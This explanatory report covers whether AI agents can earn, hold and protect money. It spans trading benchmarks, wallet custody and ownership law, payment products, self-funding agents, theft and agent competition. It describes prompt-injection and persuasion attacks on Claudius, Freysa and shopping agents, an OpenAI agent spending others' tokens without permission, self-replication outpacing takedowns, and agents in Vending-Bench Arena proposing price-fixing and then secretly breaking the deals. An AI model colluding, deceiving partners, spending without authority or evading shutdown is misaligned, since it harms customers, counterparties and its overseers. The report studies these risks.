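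*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet on a replay of a season of English football at bookmakers' real odds. Every model lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, which means a winning bet on a 50% chance pays about $1.90 for each dollar staked instead of $2. A bettor must win nearly 53% of such bets to break even.

These models are older than the ones that did so well on Metaculus later in the year, and the newer ones would probably lose less. Whether they would make money depends on who else is trading. An agent can do well in a forecasting contest by being accurate, but to profit in a market it must be more accurate than the price, which becomes more accurate as other traders adopt the same models.

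Trading agents are also limited by what they can access. In the Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished, Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, says the same agents should do better inside a good hedge fund, which has private research and executes its trades more cheaply. In the essay *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, an investor finds public results so far "indistinguishable from random" and expects anyone with a working strategy to keep quiet about it.

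An agent's identity matters less in trading than in freelance work, because once the operator has opened an account, the market fills orders regardless of who places them. The main limit on earnings is skill relative to other traders, so a better model would help an agent only while its rivals lacked it.

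## Who holds the keys and who legally owns the money

Any profit an agent makes by trading belongs to its operator, so an agent can make a lot of money without owning any of it. The operator can usually also change the account's password.

Being able to move money, being allowed to move it and owning it are three different things. Ability depends on keys and passwords. Permission comes from the owner, or from the terms of a bank or platform. Ownership is a matter of law, which determines who wins a dispute over the money, who owes tax on it and whose creditors can claim it.

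| Who | Can move the money | Has permission | Owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen key | Yes | No | No |
| An owner who has lost the key | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employee with a company card | Up to a limit | Yes | No |
| An agent with its own crypto wallet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truth Terminal in October 2024 | No | No | No |

Most agents can spend money they don't own, like an employee with a company card. This hardly matters for running a shop, but it matters for building up capital, because the owner can take the money away.

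### Keys, limits and enclaves

An agent with a wallet's only signing key has full control of the money in it. Operators have several ways to give it less.

One arrangement is a multi-signature wallet, which needs signatures from several keys to make a payment. The law firm Walkers (2025) calls such wallets essential for online communities that hold funds in common. Suppose an agent and two people each hold one key, and any two keys can approve a payment. The agent needs one person's consent to spend anything, but the two people can empty the wallet without the agent. If the agent and its operator must both sign, either can block a payment.

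A spending limit is simpler. The wallet's software, or the company that runs the account, rejects any payment above a set amount. The agent can make smaller payments freely, but whoever can change the limit ultimately controls what it can spend.

A hardware enclave can take some of that control away from the operator. It is a sealed-off part of a processor where a program can create a key and sign with it without the machine's owner seeing the key or the program's data. An enclave can also issue a certificate showing which code it is running, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3). An operator could use this certificate to convince outsiders that only the agent can spend the money.

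The guarantee has gaps. Users must trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the enclave's own secret key, and attacks on the hardware may succeed. The certificate also means little to people who haven't seen the code, which might contain an instruction to pay the operator. The operator can still switch the machine off, and if the only copy of the wallet's key is inside, nobody can then spend the money.

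The issuer of a currency may also have some control. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar. Allen and colleagues note that the two main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. Circle could therefore freeze the 22.61 USDC in the wallet of the Polish developer's agent.

### Truth Terminal's wallet

In October 2024, as the first reports of an AI millionaire spread, Ayrey wrote that the bot's wallet "is managed by me and will be transferred to a legal entity", according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*. He had in mind a trust or something similar, and promised to leave the tokens alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. He also mentioned a strong pull towards letting the bot make its own transactions, which he considered the least interesting part of the project.

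Ayrey's statement is better evidence, at least for 2024, than accounts that give the bot more control, because he was the one moving the money. Qu and colleagues, for example, describe Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet. The confusion is understandable, since a wallet in the bot's name sounds like one the bot controls.

Legal ownership is less clear. The people who sent tokens meant them for the bot, but the bot could not legally receive a gift. The tokens most likely belonged to Ayrey, whatever he intended to do with them, until he transferred them to someone else.

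When Ayrey and the finance committee sold the Fartcoin in January 2025, news reports disagreed about who the seller was. Amaral described the bot as dumping the coins in a headline, while Jakobson named Ayrey in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. Nobody seems to have reported that the sale legally required the bot's consent.

Accounts of the governance also conflict. Some describe a council that had to approve any use of the money. However, ChainCatcher reported in January 2025 that a lasting council structure was still only planned, so the committee may have made the decision before any such council existed.

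The legal entity is now the Truth Collective, a non-profit set up to own the bot's assets until an AI can own them itself. This has advantages over Ayrey's personal control because a non-profit generally can't hand its surplus to the people who run it, and it can outlast them. But people still make its decisions, and when an AI could take over depends on legislators.

### What payment firms opened to agents in 2026

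*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) quotes the view that agents' inability to transact and hold currency was a "huge limiting factor". In 2026 several large firms made it much easier for agents to transact.

Coinbase for Agents came first, on June 11. Riley (2026), in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, explains that a user links an existing Coinbase account and sets spending limits, and an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can then trade and pay for services. The agent can work from the main balance or from a separate portfolio without seeing the user's other holdings. Users can ask for a single recommendation or let the agent run a strategy by itself. According to Daodu (2026), in *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account*, the user owns the money throughout and bears most of the risk.

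Coinbase has also released a more restrictive tool. Basis Desk's *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (2026) reports that the tool lets an assistant prepare swaps, transfers and small payments, but a person must approve each one.

Wallet access on the Base blockchain followed in November. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* reports that agents can use it to receive, transfer and spend money. An agent with customers would need to be able to receive payments. Who owns the money depends on who runs the agent. Whether anyone can revoke access depends on who else has the keys, and an operator with a copy can empty the wallet at any time.

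On November 13, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) explains that the user adds a bank card once, then reviews the items and total before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real one.

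| Product | Whose money | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | The user's, in a Coinbase account | The user, by cutting its funds or limits, and Coinbase |
| Wallets on Base | Legally, that of the person or company behind the agent | Anyone else who has the key or controls the wallet's rules |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user's, on a bank card | The user, at every purchase, and the card's issuer |

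All three products are called wallets or accounts for agents, but they give agents very different powers. *SoK* (2026), a security review of agents that handle money, uses "digital wallet" for everything from keys on a blockchain to borrowed card details. It reserves "autonomous financial agent" for systems that don't need a person to approve each transaction. By that definition, an agent using ChatGPT Wallet doesn't yet qualify, but one left to trade through Coinbase might.

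The approvals may not last, because OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on amounts, categories or time periods. Visa had already agreed in June to build such controls into OpenAI's agents. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set caps and choose which merchants an agent could pay, and Visa would handle fraud checks and refunds.

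The firms have commercial reasons to go further. Coinbase cites projections that agents could handle about 20% of e-commerce by 2030. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, but its earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4%, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, a billion dollars of purchases would bring in $40 million. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, so a billion dollars of purchases would average less than a dollar per user.

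Constantin reports that United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and that the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan block them too. Banks worry that customers will deny having authorised what an agent bought. An agent may therefore have money and its owner's permission to spend it, but still be unable to buy from some firms.

These products also do little to help an agent accumulate money. ChatGPT Wallet is for buying things, and a Coinbase user can withdraw whatever the agent has earned.

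### Why an AI cannot own money

Property law recognises people and certain organisations, such as companies, as owners. An AI model is neither, so the law treats it as something that people own or use. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that agents therefore can't own assets, make binding agreements or prove who they are without a human sponsor. The paper also claims that agents can't hold or transfer value. That is true of legal title, but in practice an agent with a key can do both.

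Two court decisions from 2025 would also count against an AI agent's claim to own a wallet, though neither case was about one. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in March, a US appeals court upheld the refusal to register a copyright in a picture whose listed author was an AI system, partly because copyright belongs to the author from the start, so an author must be able to own property. In the other case, which Qu and colleagues cite, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability lawsuit over a chatbot proceed against its developers, treating the chatbot as something its makers might be liable for.

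Identity checks are a separate obstacle. Forming a company doesn't avoid them, because American banks generally have to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company, as well as one person who controls it.

Crypto avoids the check at the level of the wallet, but *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states that blockchain does not resolve legal responsibility or fix poor governance. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, writes that regulators who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not expect software to make transactions with no human involved. Some older distinctions still help. Allen and colleagues point to US guidance from 2013 under which people who only use virtual currency are not money transmitters, but businesses that exchange it for others are. An operator whose agent spends the operator's own coins probably counts as a user, while one whose agent exchanges coins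 for customers may need a licence.

### Companies and trusts as shells

If an AI can't own money, perhaps a company could own it and the AI could run the company. Ordinarily, a person forms the company, opens its accounts and lets an agent make the decisions. Andon Labs' shop and café work more or less this way. This is legal and easy, but the owners can overrule or replace the agent.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a company could own property with no owners of its own and software in charge. In his proposal, somebody would form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. The usual objection is that most statutes dissolve a company that stays without members for too long. A court might also refuse to allow a use of the company form that the legislature never intended. Using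 an ordinary corporation would be no easier, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, because its directors must be human.

Trusts have a different weakness. A trustee owns the assets and must use them for somebody else's benefit, but an AI beneficiary couldn't sue a trustee who wasted the money. American states allow trusts for pets, which can't sue either, by having a person enforce the terms. A similar trust could pay an agent's server bills, though other people would be spending the money on the agent's behalf.

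Lawmakers could also create a new kind of legal person. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited version in which an agent would not have human-like rights but could be sued or fined and would have to carry insurance or post a bond. The aim is to give people harmed by an agent a defendant with assets.

The best-known objection to giving agents legal personality is that it could shield their operators from liability. Suppose an operator gives an agent $1,000 and its own legal identity, and the agent causes $1 million of damage. The victims can recover only $1,000, and the operator may already have taken out the profits. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds and keep the people who enable or benefit from the agent liable as well.

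A court can order a bank to freeze an agent's account, and it can put pressure on a stablecoin issuer. But if the money is in bitcoin and the only key is in an enclave, there may be nobody who can carry out an order to seize it. The technology that best protects an agent's money from its operator also makes it harder to give the agent legal rights safely.

### Agents that fund their own running costs

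*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Qu and colleagues, describes what an agent would need to do without an owner. It would have to work without real-time human oversight, earn and spend enough to keep itself going, survive the loss of any one computer, and adapt when conditions change. The paper arranges these abilities into four levels:

1. The agent uses tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money.
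2. It controls its own funds and covers its costs.
3. It copies itself to new machines.
4. It also changes its own strategies and code as platforms and markets change.

An agent at the second level can be rich and still easy to stop, because it depends on a particular host or on an account in somebody's name. If the host shuts it down, its balance is no help. At the third level, what matters is whether new copies start faster than others can remove them:

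rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

If hosts remove two copies a day and the remaining copies start three, the number of copies grows. But every copy costs money, so this growth depends on agents becoming profitable first.

Qu and colleagues also consider who would get the copies' earnings. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep everything. All of them could share a wallet with the developer, who could cut them off by withdrawing the money. Or each could keep a private wallet and send part of any surplus to the developer, like a tax. The researchers expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier. That is plausible, and it means the first self-funding agents would probably still make money for their developers.

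In the IC3 survey, Allen and colleagues are more sceptical about what a wallet changes. They call it a common misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They distinguish an agent's ability to act on its own judgment from its resistance to tampering or shutdown. Today's agents have much of the first, but a wallet gives them neither. It only automates payments, which ordinary financial systems can also do, and operators can still turn off the servers. The advantage Allen and colleagues see in blockchains is neutrality, since a blockchain can treat an agent's payment like anyone else's.

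The two papers disagree less than their tones suggest. Both accept that an agent with a wallet and a single host is easy to shut down. Qu and colleagues consider the next steps possible in the near term. Allen and colleagues also list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, but they call for research into which threats are realistic.

There is little sign of such agents so far. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which categorizes work on AI and blockchains, finds that agents funding themselves through their own revenue fall into one of the emptiest categories. Even claims of simple autonomy are often hard to confirm. Another IC3 paper surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects involving AI agents and found no clear evidence on most platforms that agents were trading on their own, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*.

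### Whether a nominee is enough

Custody and ownership support the ceiling reading in one respect, because a model does not become a legal person by becoming more capable. It may fill in a bank's forms perfectly, but it can't truthfully supply personal details such as a date of birth. Only legislatures and courts can change a model's legal status, and they have no reason to act as quickly as developers release new models.

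Yet an agent may not need legal standing to control a great deal of money. It needs one willing nominee who legally owns the accounts and follows its decisions. Operators already do this. Nobody has to deceive the bank if the operator openly owns the account and lets software manage it. Payment firms are also making this arrangement easier every few months.

The weakness of a nominee is that the money really is the nominee's. If he keeps it, the agent can't take him to court. Suppose he values future income at a discount of 10% a year, so that a permanent fee of $1,000 a year is worth $10,000 to him today. A purely selfish nominee will then stay loyal only if

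yearly fee ≥ 10% × balance

If a nominee must be paid 10% of the balance each year not to take an agent's money, the fee is $1,000 on $10,000 and $100 million on $1 billion. Most people are more honest than this assumes, and the agent could also divide the money among several nominees or use a secure enclave to stop them from moving crypto without its approval. But these measures don't give the agent a legal claim to a bank account or a building.

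Ordinary companies protect their money by having several people with a stake in it. Shareholders and lenders can sue a director who steals it, and they would do so whether he took instructions from an AI or a consultant. An agent could direct billions inside such a company without owning any of it, much as a fund manager does. But the people whose lawsuits protect the money are also entitled to the profits, and they can dismiss the agent.

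## Theft and manipulation

An operator may never recover money stolen from an agent, even with a perfect legal claim to it. Nobody can reverse a completed payment on a blockchain, whereas a bank can often cancel a fraudulent payment.

An agent that sells things also has to answer strangers, and their messages can change what it does because they reach the model as text, just as the operator's instructions do. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the terms "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that put malicious instructions in material an agent may read, such as an email or a web page.

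An agent can lose its money without a real attack. In February 2026, somebody on X asked an agent named Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent to turn $50,000 into $1 million. The agent sent the stranger its entire holding of a memecoin called LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the tokens at $441,788, while Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) puts them at roughly $250,000 at the time. Sikder also reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended. This is plausible, because a thousandth of either sum is a few hundred dollars, a reasonable value for 4 SOL. The stranger sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

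OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to the agent misinterpreting the request, while observers cited by Whale Alert suspect a misplaced decimal point or an interface fault. The agent had no way to recover the tokens.

A thief can target the model's judgement, the software around it or the people who run it. A more capable model helps most against attacks on its judgement.

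### Talking an agent out of its money

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let a Claude-based agent, Claudius, run a vending machine in its newsroom. According to Joanna Stern's article, which To Vima republished, nearly 70 journalists could message the agent, and one of them exchanged more than 140 messages with it. The journalists persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. By then, it was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's original headline, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars", presumably because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

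Anthropic then supplied a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a second agent to act as chief executive and supervise Claudius. For a while, Claudius refused to lower its prices. Then a reporter deceived Claudius, which passed the false claims on to the chief executive agent, and that agent agreed to make everything free again. A supervising agent adds little protection if it accepts the other agent's reports without checking them.

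These results probably make current agents look more gullible than they are. Both models are old, and Anthropic's Logan Graham told Stern that the one in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models customers use. The journalists were also unusually persistent given that they were trying to get free crisps. But an agent with a large balance should also attract persistent people, and they will try to get something more valuable.

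Freysa was a game from November 2024 in which players tried to persuade an AI agent to break its one rule, never to send anyone its money. Players paid a fee for each message, and whoever succeeded would win the whole pool. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them succeeded. The prize was 13.19 ETH, or about $47,000 according to Bitcoinist. Willison puts it at around $45,000, and a small change in the price of ETH would explain the difference.

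The fee had reached $444.36 by the end. At that price, a message was worth sending if its chance of success was above

$444.36 / $47,000 ≈ 0.95%

Most of each failed player's fee went into the prize pool, so every failure made the next attempt more attractive. Freysa resisted 481 of 482 attempts and lost the entire pool on the other one. The makers had designed the game to end that way, and a current model would probably have held out longer. But anyone trying to rob an agent that holds enough money would make the same calculation as Freysa's players, weighing the cost of an attempt against the chance of success and the amount they could win.

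### Getting in through the software

The agent aixbt, which posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55 ETH on March 18, 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) rounds the loss to $100,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts it at 55.5 ETH, worth $106,200.

The attacker gained access to the dashboard that controlled the agent, and the agent followed the fraudulent instructions sent from it. The agent's maintainer said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". A more suspicious model might have questioned the payments, but an operator can't run an agent that treats every order from its own control panel as a trick. The damage was limited because the money was in a separate wallet, used for building model portfolios, and the attacker did not reach the main systems.

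This kind of weakness is common in the systems agents use to trade. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 structural flaws across three platforms already in use. One flaw let an attacker redirect a customer's payment while leaving valid signatures and a normal-looking record. The attack deceived several widely used commercial models, but Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, detected and refused it. A model's judgement can therefore sometimes make up for bad software, but repairing the platform is more dependable because it protects every agent there, whichever model the agent runs.

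### Going after the people

In October 2024, while the press was calling Truth Terminal a millionaire, thieves took over Ayrey's own X account. They used it to promote a memecoin and made about $600,000, twelve times Andreessen's grant to the bot. The money came from traders who trusted the account. Improving Truth Terminal's model would not have protected those traders, because the thieves didn't need to go through the bot.

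A much larger theft shows the effort attackers will make when the balance is big enough. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit. The wallet needed signatures from several people, a safeguard operators also use to control an agent's money. *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attackers deceived the signers about what they were approving. No AI agent was involved, but the people who approve an agent's transactions could be deceived in the same way.

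### How often current models fall for it

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful without telling the user, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers did not run out of attacks that worked.

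Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound because the participants could see the agent's conversation before they attacked, which a real thief usually can't. Gray Swan has repeated the competition throughout 2026, with scenarios that include unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Newer models do much better on a benchmark that grew out of this work. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these success rates for attackers from July:

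| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |

If the attempts were independent, a 3.1% chance per attempt would give attackers a 38% chance of success within 15, almost twice the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly in some situations and never in others. Repeated attempts therefore help attackers less than they would if each attempt were independent, but they still help. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. No attacks on the same model succeeded in a restricted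 coding environment.

Opus 4.6 also did well outside the laboratory. Willison describes a challenge in which 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to get a secret out of an assistant running the model, and all failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. At 0.05%, a thief would still have a 39% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Willison is impressed but advises against using such an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, which would include emptying a crypto wallet.

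Reading the emails cost the assistant's owner $500 in model usage, or about 8 cents per email. Failed attacks can therefore hurt a small business too. An agent that makes a profit of $10 a day would need 50 days to pay that bill.

### Misleading an agent in a sale

A dishonest seller can take an agent's money by getting it to overpay, without breaking into anything. The suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 already try this, but a simulation can't show how often it would happen with real listings. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested whether a claim in a seller's product description could steer a shopping agent to a more expensive item. It worked 23% to 73% of the time on seventeen Google models, 41% of the time on GPT-5.5, and 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5.

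These attacks are hard to stop because the description contains no instruction for the model to refuse, only a statement that may be false. The purchase also passes every security check, since the agent chose that product at its listed price. Louck and colleagues could catch the attack only by asking the user to confirm the extra spending.

Manipulation can make an agent overpay by a large margin. In one example from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent under sustained persuasion bought a $49.99 shirt when the cheapest option was $13.71. An agent that bought its stock this way would have trouble making a profit.

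Agents that sell, by contrast, face customers who demand refunds and discounts they aren't entitled to. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) found that such attempts succeeded about 56% of the time in simulated airline support but only 2–6% in several other settings, including a second-hand marketplace. An operator may therefore be able to avoid much of the risk by choosing a suitable business. The tested models are about a year old, so the difference between settings is probably more informative than the rates themselves.

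### Whether capability makes agents safer

More capable models aren't reliably harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation between models' scores on a difficult science test and how often attacks on them succeeded (r = −0.31, not statistically significant). In the shopping test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the promoted product 67% of the time, compared with 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and smaller model.

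Resistance to attacks seems to depend more on whether a developer has trained for it. That is encouraging, because developers can choose to do so, and Anthropic has clearly made progress. Protective software also helps. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without such software and never with it. Attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.93% of the time without the software.

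Attackers can use better models too. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and compared it with human testers on a copy of the Gray Swan competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans succeeded in 13%. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak (talk out of its safety rules) than GPT-5.6 Sol, but can also find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

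Developers have one advantage: they can attack a model with their own best tools before releasing it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks hidden in content the agent was reading worked more often, 3.77% of the time, and an agent running a business constantly reads content that could contain such attacks.

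Thieves have the advantage of choosing their target. They can pick an agent whose operator saved money by using a cheaper model, or ignore the model and go after the dashboard. (An agent can also be the thief, as when an OpenAI research model paid its fees on a test network in June 2026 with somebody else's nearly worthless tokens, which Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports it did without permission, but taking money is not earning it.)

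The problem is worse when many agents share a model and set-up, because a trick that works on one may work on all of them, whereas a human con artist has to deceive each shopkeeper separately. The trick may even work on different models. The 44 attacks in the competition's benchmark that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

The cost of developing an attack matters less when a thief can reuse it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports finding no general method of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Those tests concerned help with weapons and cyberattacks, not theft. If a reliable way of robbing an agent cost the same, a thief would lose money using it to steal $1,000 from one shop, but would profit from using it on a thousand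 identical shops with $1,000 each.

### Larger balances attract more attacks

The risk also rises with the balance of a single agent, because thieves will make more effort for a larger prize. Suppose they spend 0.1% of an agent's balance each year on trying to rob it. Each attempt costs them 10 cents, and one in 10,000 succeeds and takes everything. The price is not far from what the competition paid, since its $40,000 in prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt. The chance of a theft within a year is

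1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts.

| Balance | Attempts per year | Chance of theft | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | $1 |
| $10,000 | 100 | 1% | $100 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | $9,500 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 63% | $632,000 |

The balance grows a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, but the expected loss grows more than 600,000-fold. As long as the chance of theft is small, the expected loss is proportional to the square of the balance. An agent's record of losing nothing with $1,000 in its wallet is therefore very weak evidence of how it would manage with $1 million.

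The example probably understates how quickly attacks would increase. At $1,000, thieves spend a dollar to steal a dollar on average, so they have little reason to bother. At $100,000, they spend $100 and can expect $9,500, which would attract more thieves.

If a new model is ten times harder to rob, so that only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the chance of losing the $1 million falls from 63% to 9.5%. But if thieves use the same model to make their attempts ten times cheaper, they can afford ten times as many, and the chance returns to 63%. The risk therefore depends on a thief's chance of success per dollar spent. For an agent to grow from $10,000 to $1 billion with the same 1% annual risk, that chance per dollar would have to fall 100,000-fold.

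An operator can reduce the expected loss without a better model by limiting how much the agent can spend without approval. If an agent with $1 million can spend only $10,000 before a person has to approve more, a thief who fools it gets at most $10,000. The expected loss from fooling the agent then falls to about $100 a year, provided that the person notices the first theft before adding money to the wallet. A thief could still take the other $990,000 by fooling whoever can release it, as happened with Bybit's signers.

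Large companies hold billions despite the risk of theft, so theft does not set a fixed limit on how much money an agent could manage. But these companies rely on insurers, auditors, banks that can stop payments, and staff who check one another's work. Better models will probably let agents handle larger sums alone than they can now. For an agent that holds its money in crypto and operates without oversight, though, theft is likely to remain a serious bottleneck however capable the model becomes, because a larger balance gives attackers reason to put more effort into stealing it.

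## What changes as the sums grow

An agent that holds or earns large sums attracts thieves and competitors. Few of the early agents made enough for anyone to want to compete with them, so their results provide little evidence about how an agent would cope with rivals, or about the other limits and advantages that come with size.

### Competition between equal agents

Anyone can rent the strongest public models, so an operator whose agent finds profitable work can expect others to use the same model to compete for it. Suppose three agents sell the same drink, which costs each of them $1.50 a bottle, and customers buy 300 bottles a week from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192, while the others make nothing. The others respond by charging $2.13, and the price keeps falling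 until it reaches $1.51, when the total profit from all 300 bottles is $3 a week.

The prices in this example come from Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench 2 in which several agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs lets them trade and cooperate but scores each one separately. In July 2026 it ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 against one another for a simulated year. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

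Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. Sol averages $9,619 when it runs a machine alone and Opus 5 averages $11,182, so their totals here were 23% and 37% lower.

Some reports leave out this loss. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both give Opus 5's balance in the competition as $11,182. That is exactly its average without rivals on Andon Labs' leaderboard, so both reports almost certainly used the wrong figure.

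Competition reduced the profits but didn't eliminate them, possibly because sellers don't have to undercut each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war, and small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

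Economists have a simple condition for when such an arrangement can last. With n identical sellers, each one gets 1/n of the joint profit for as long as all of them keep to the high price. A seller that undercuts gets the whole profit once, and then a price war leaves nothing for anyone. Keeping the agreement pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is the value of a dollar of profit in the next period compared with a dollar now. Three sellers need a δ of at least 0.67, and twenty need 0.95. Software can check rivals' prices every minute, which makes the periods very short and pushes δ close to 1, so agents could in theory sustain high prices more easily than shopkeepers can.

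TechFeed reports that in the Arena, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 abandoned its deal with Kimi K3 without telling it for a week, and during that week both of Kimi K3's rivals undersold it.

Competition for work looks similar. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance platform where agents either bid for jobs or spend their turn training. Leaving aside some random variation, the platform ranks bids by

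reputation^0.6 × (client's budget / bid)^0.4

Under this rule, an agent that halves its bid can beat one whose reputation is up to 59% better. Eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies. The winner was GPT-OSS-120B, a free model from OpenAI, which earned $727. It won 93% of its bids by asking for an average of 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 bid higher, won 59% of the time and earned $703. When Chiu and colleagues published the winning prices after each round, the agents persistently undercut one another and spent less time on training.

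These models are old, and real clients may give quality more weight than the formula does. But the undercutting would probably continue with better models, since a more capable agent also works out sooner that it can win by charging a little less.

### Keeping an edge

To keep its profits, an agent needs something its rivals can't rent. A better model is the obvious candidate, but the lead it gives is short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. An agent with a one-year lead that grew its money by 10% a month would turn $10,000 into about $31,000 before those open models caught up. To reach $1 billion in that year, it would need to grow its money by about 161% a month.

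A developer that kept its best model to itself would be in a stronger position. Nobody could rent the same ability, and the developer could start with far more than $10,000 and replace the model with a better one before rivals caught up. This is probably the most likely way for agents to hold a large advantage for long, though the profits would belong to the developer. The developer would also give up the income from renting the model out, which would make its running costs harder to cover. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. A secret trading agent that made $50 million a year would cover about half a day of that bill.

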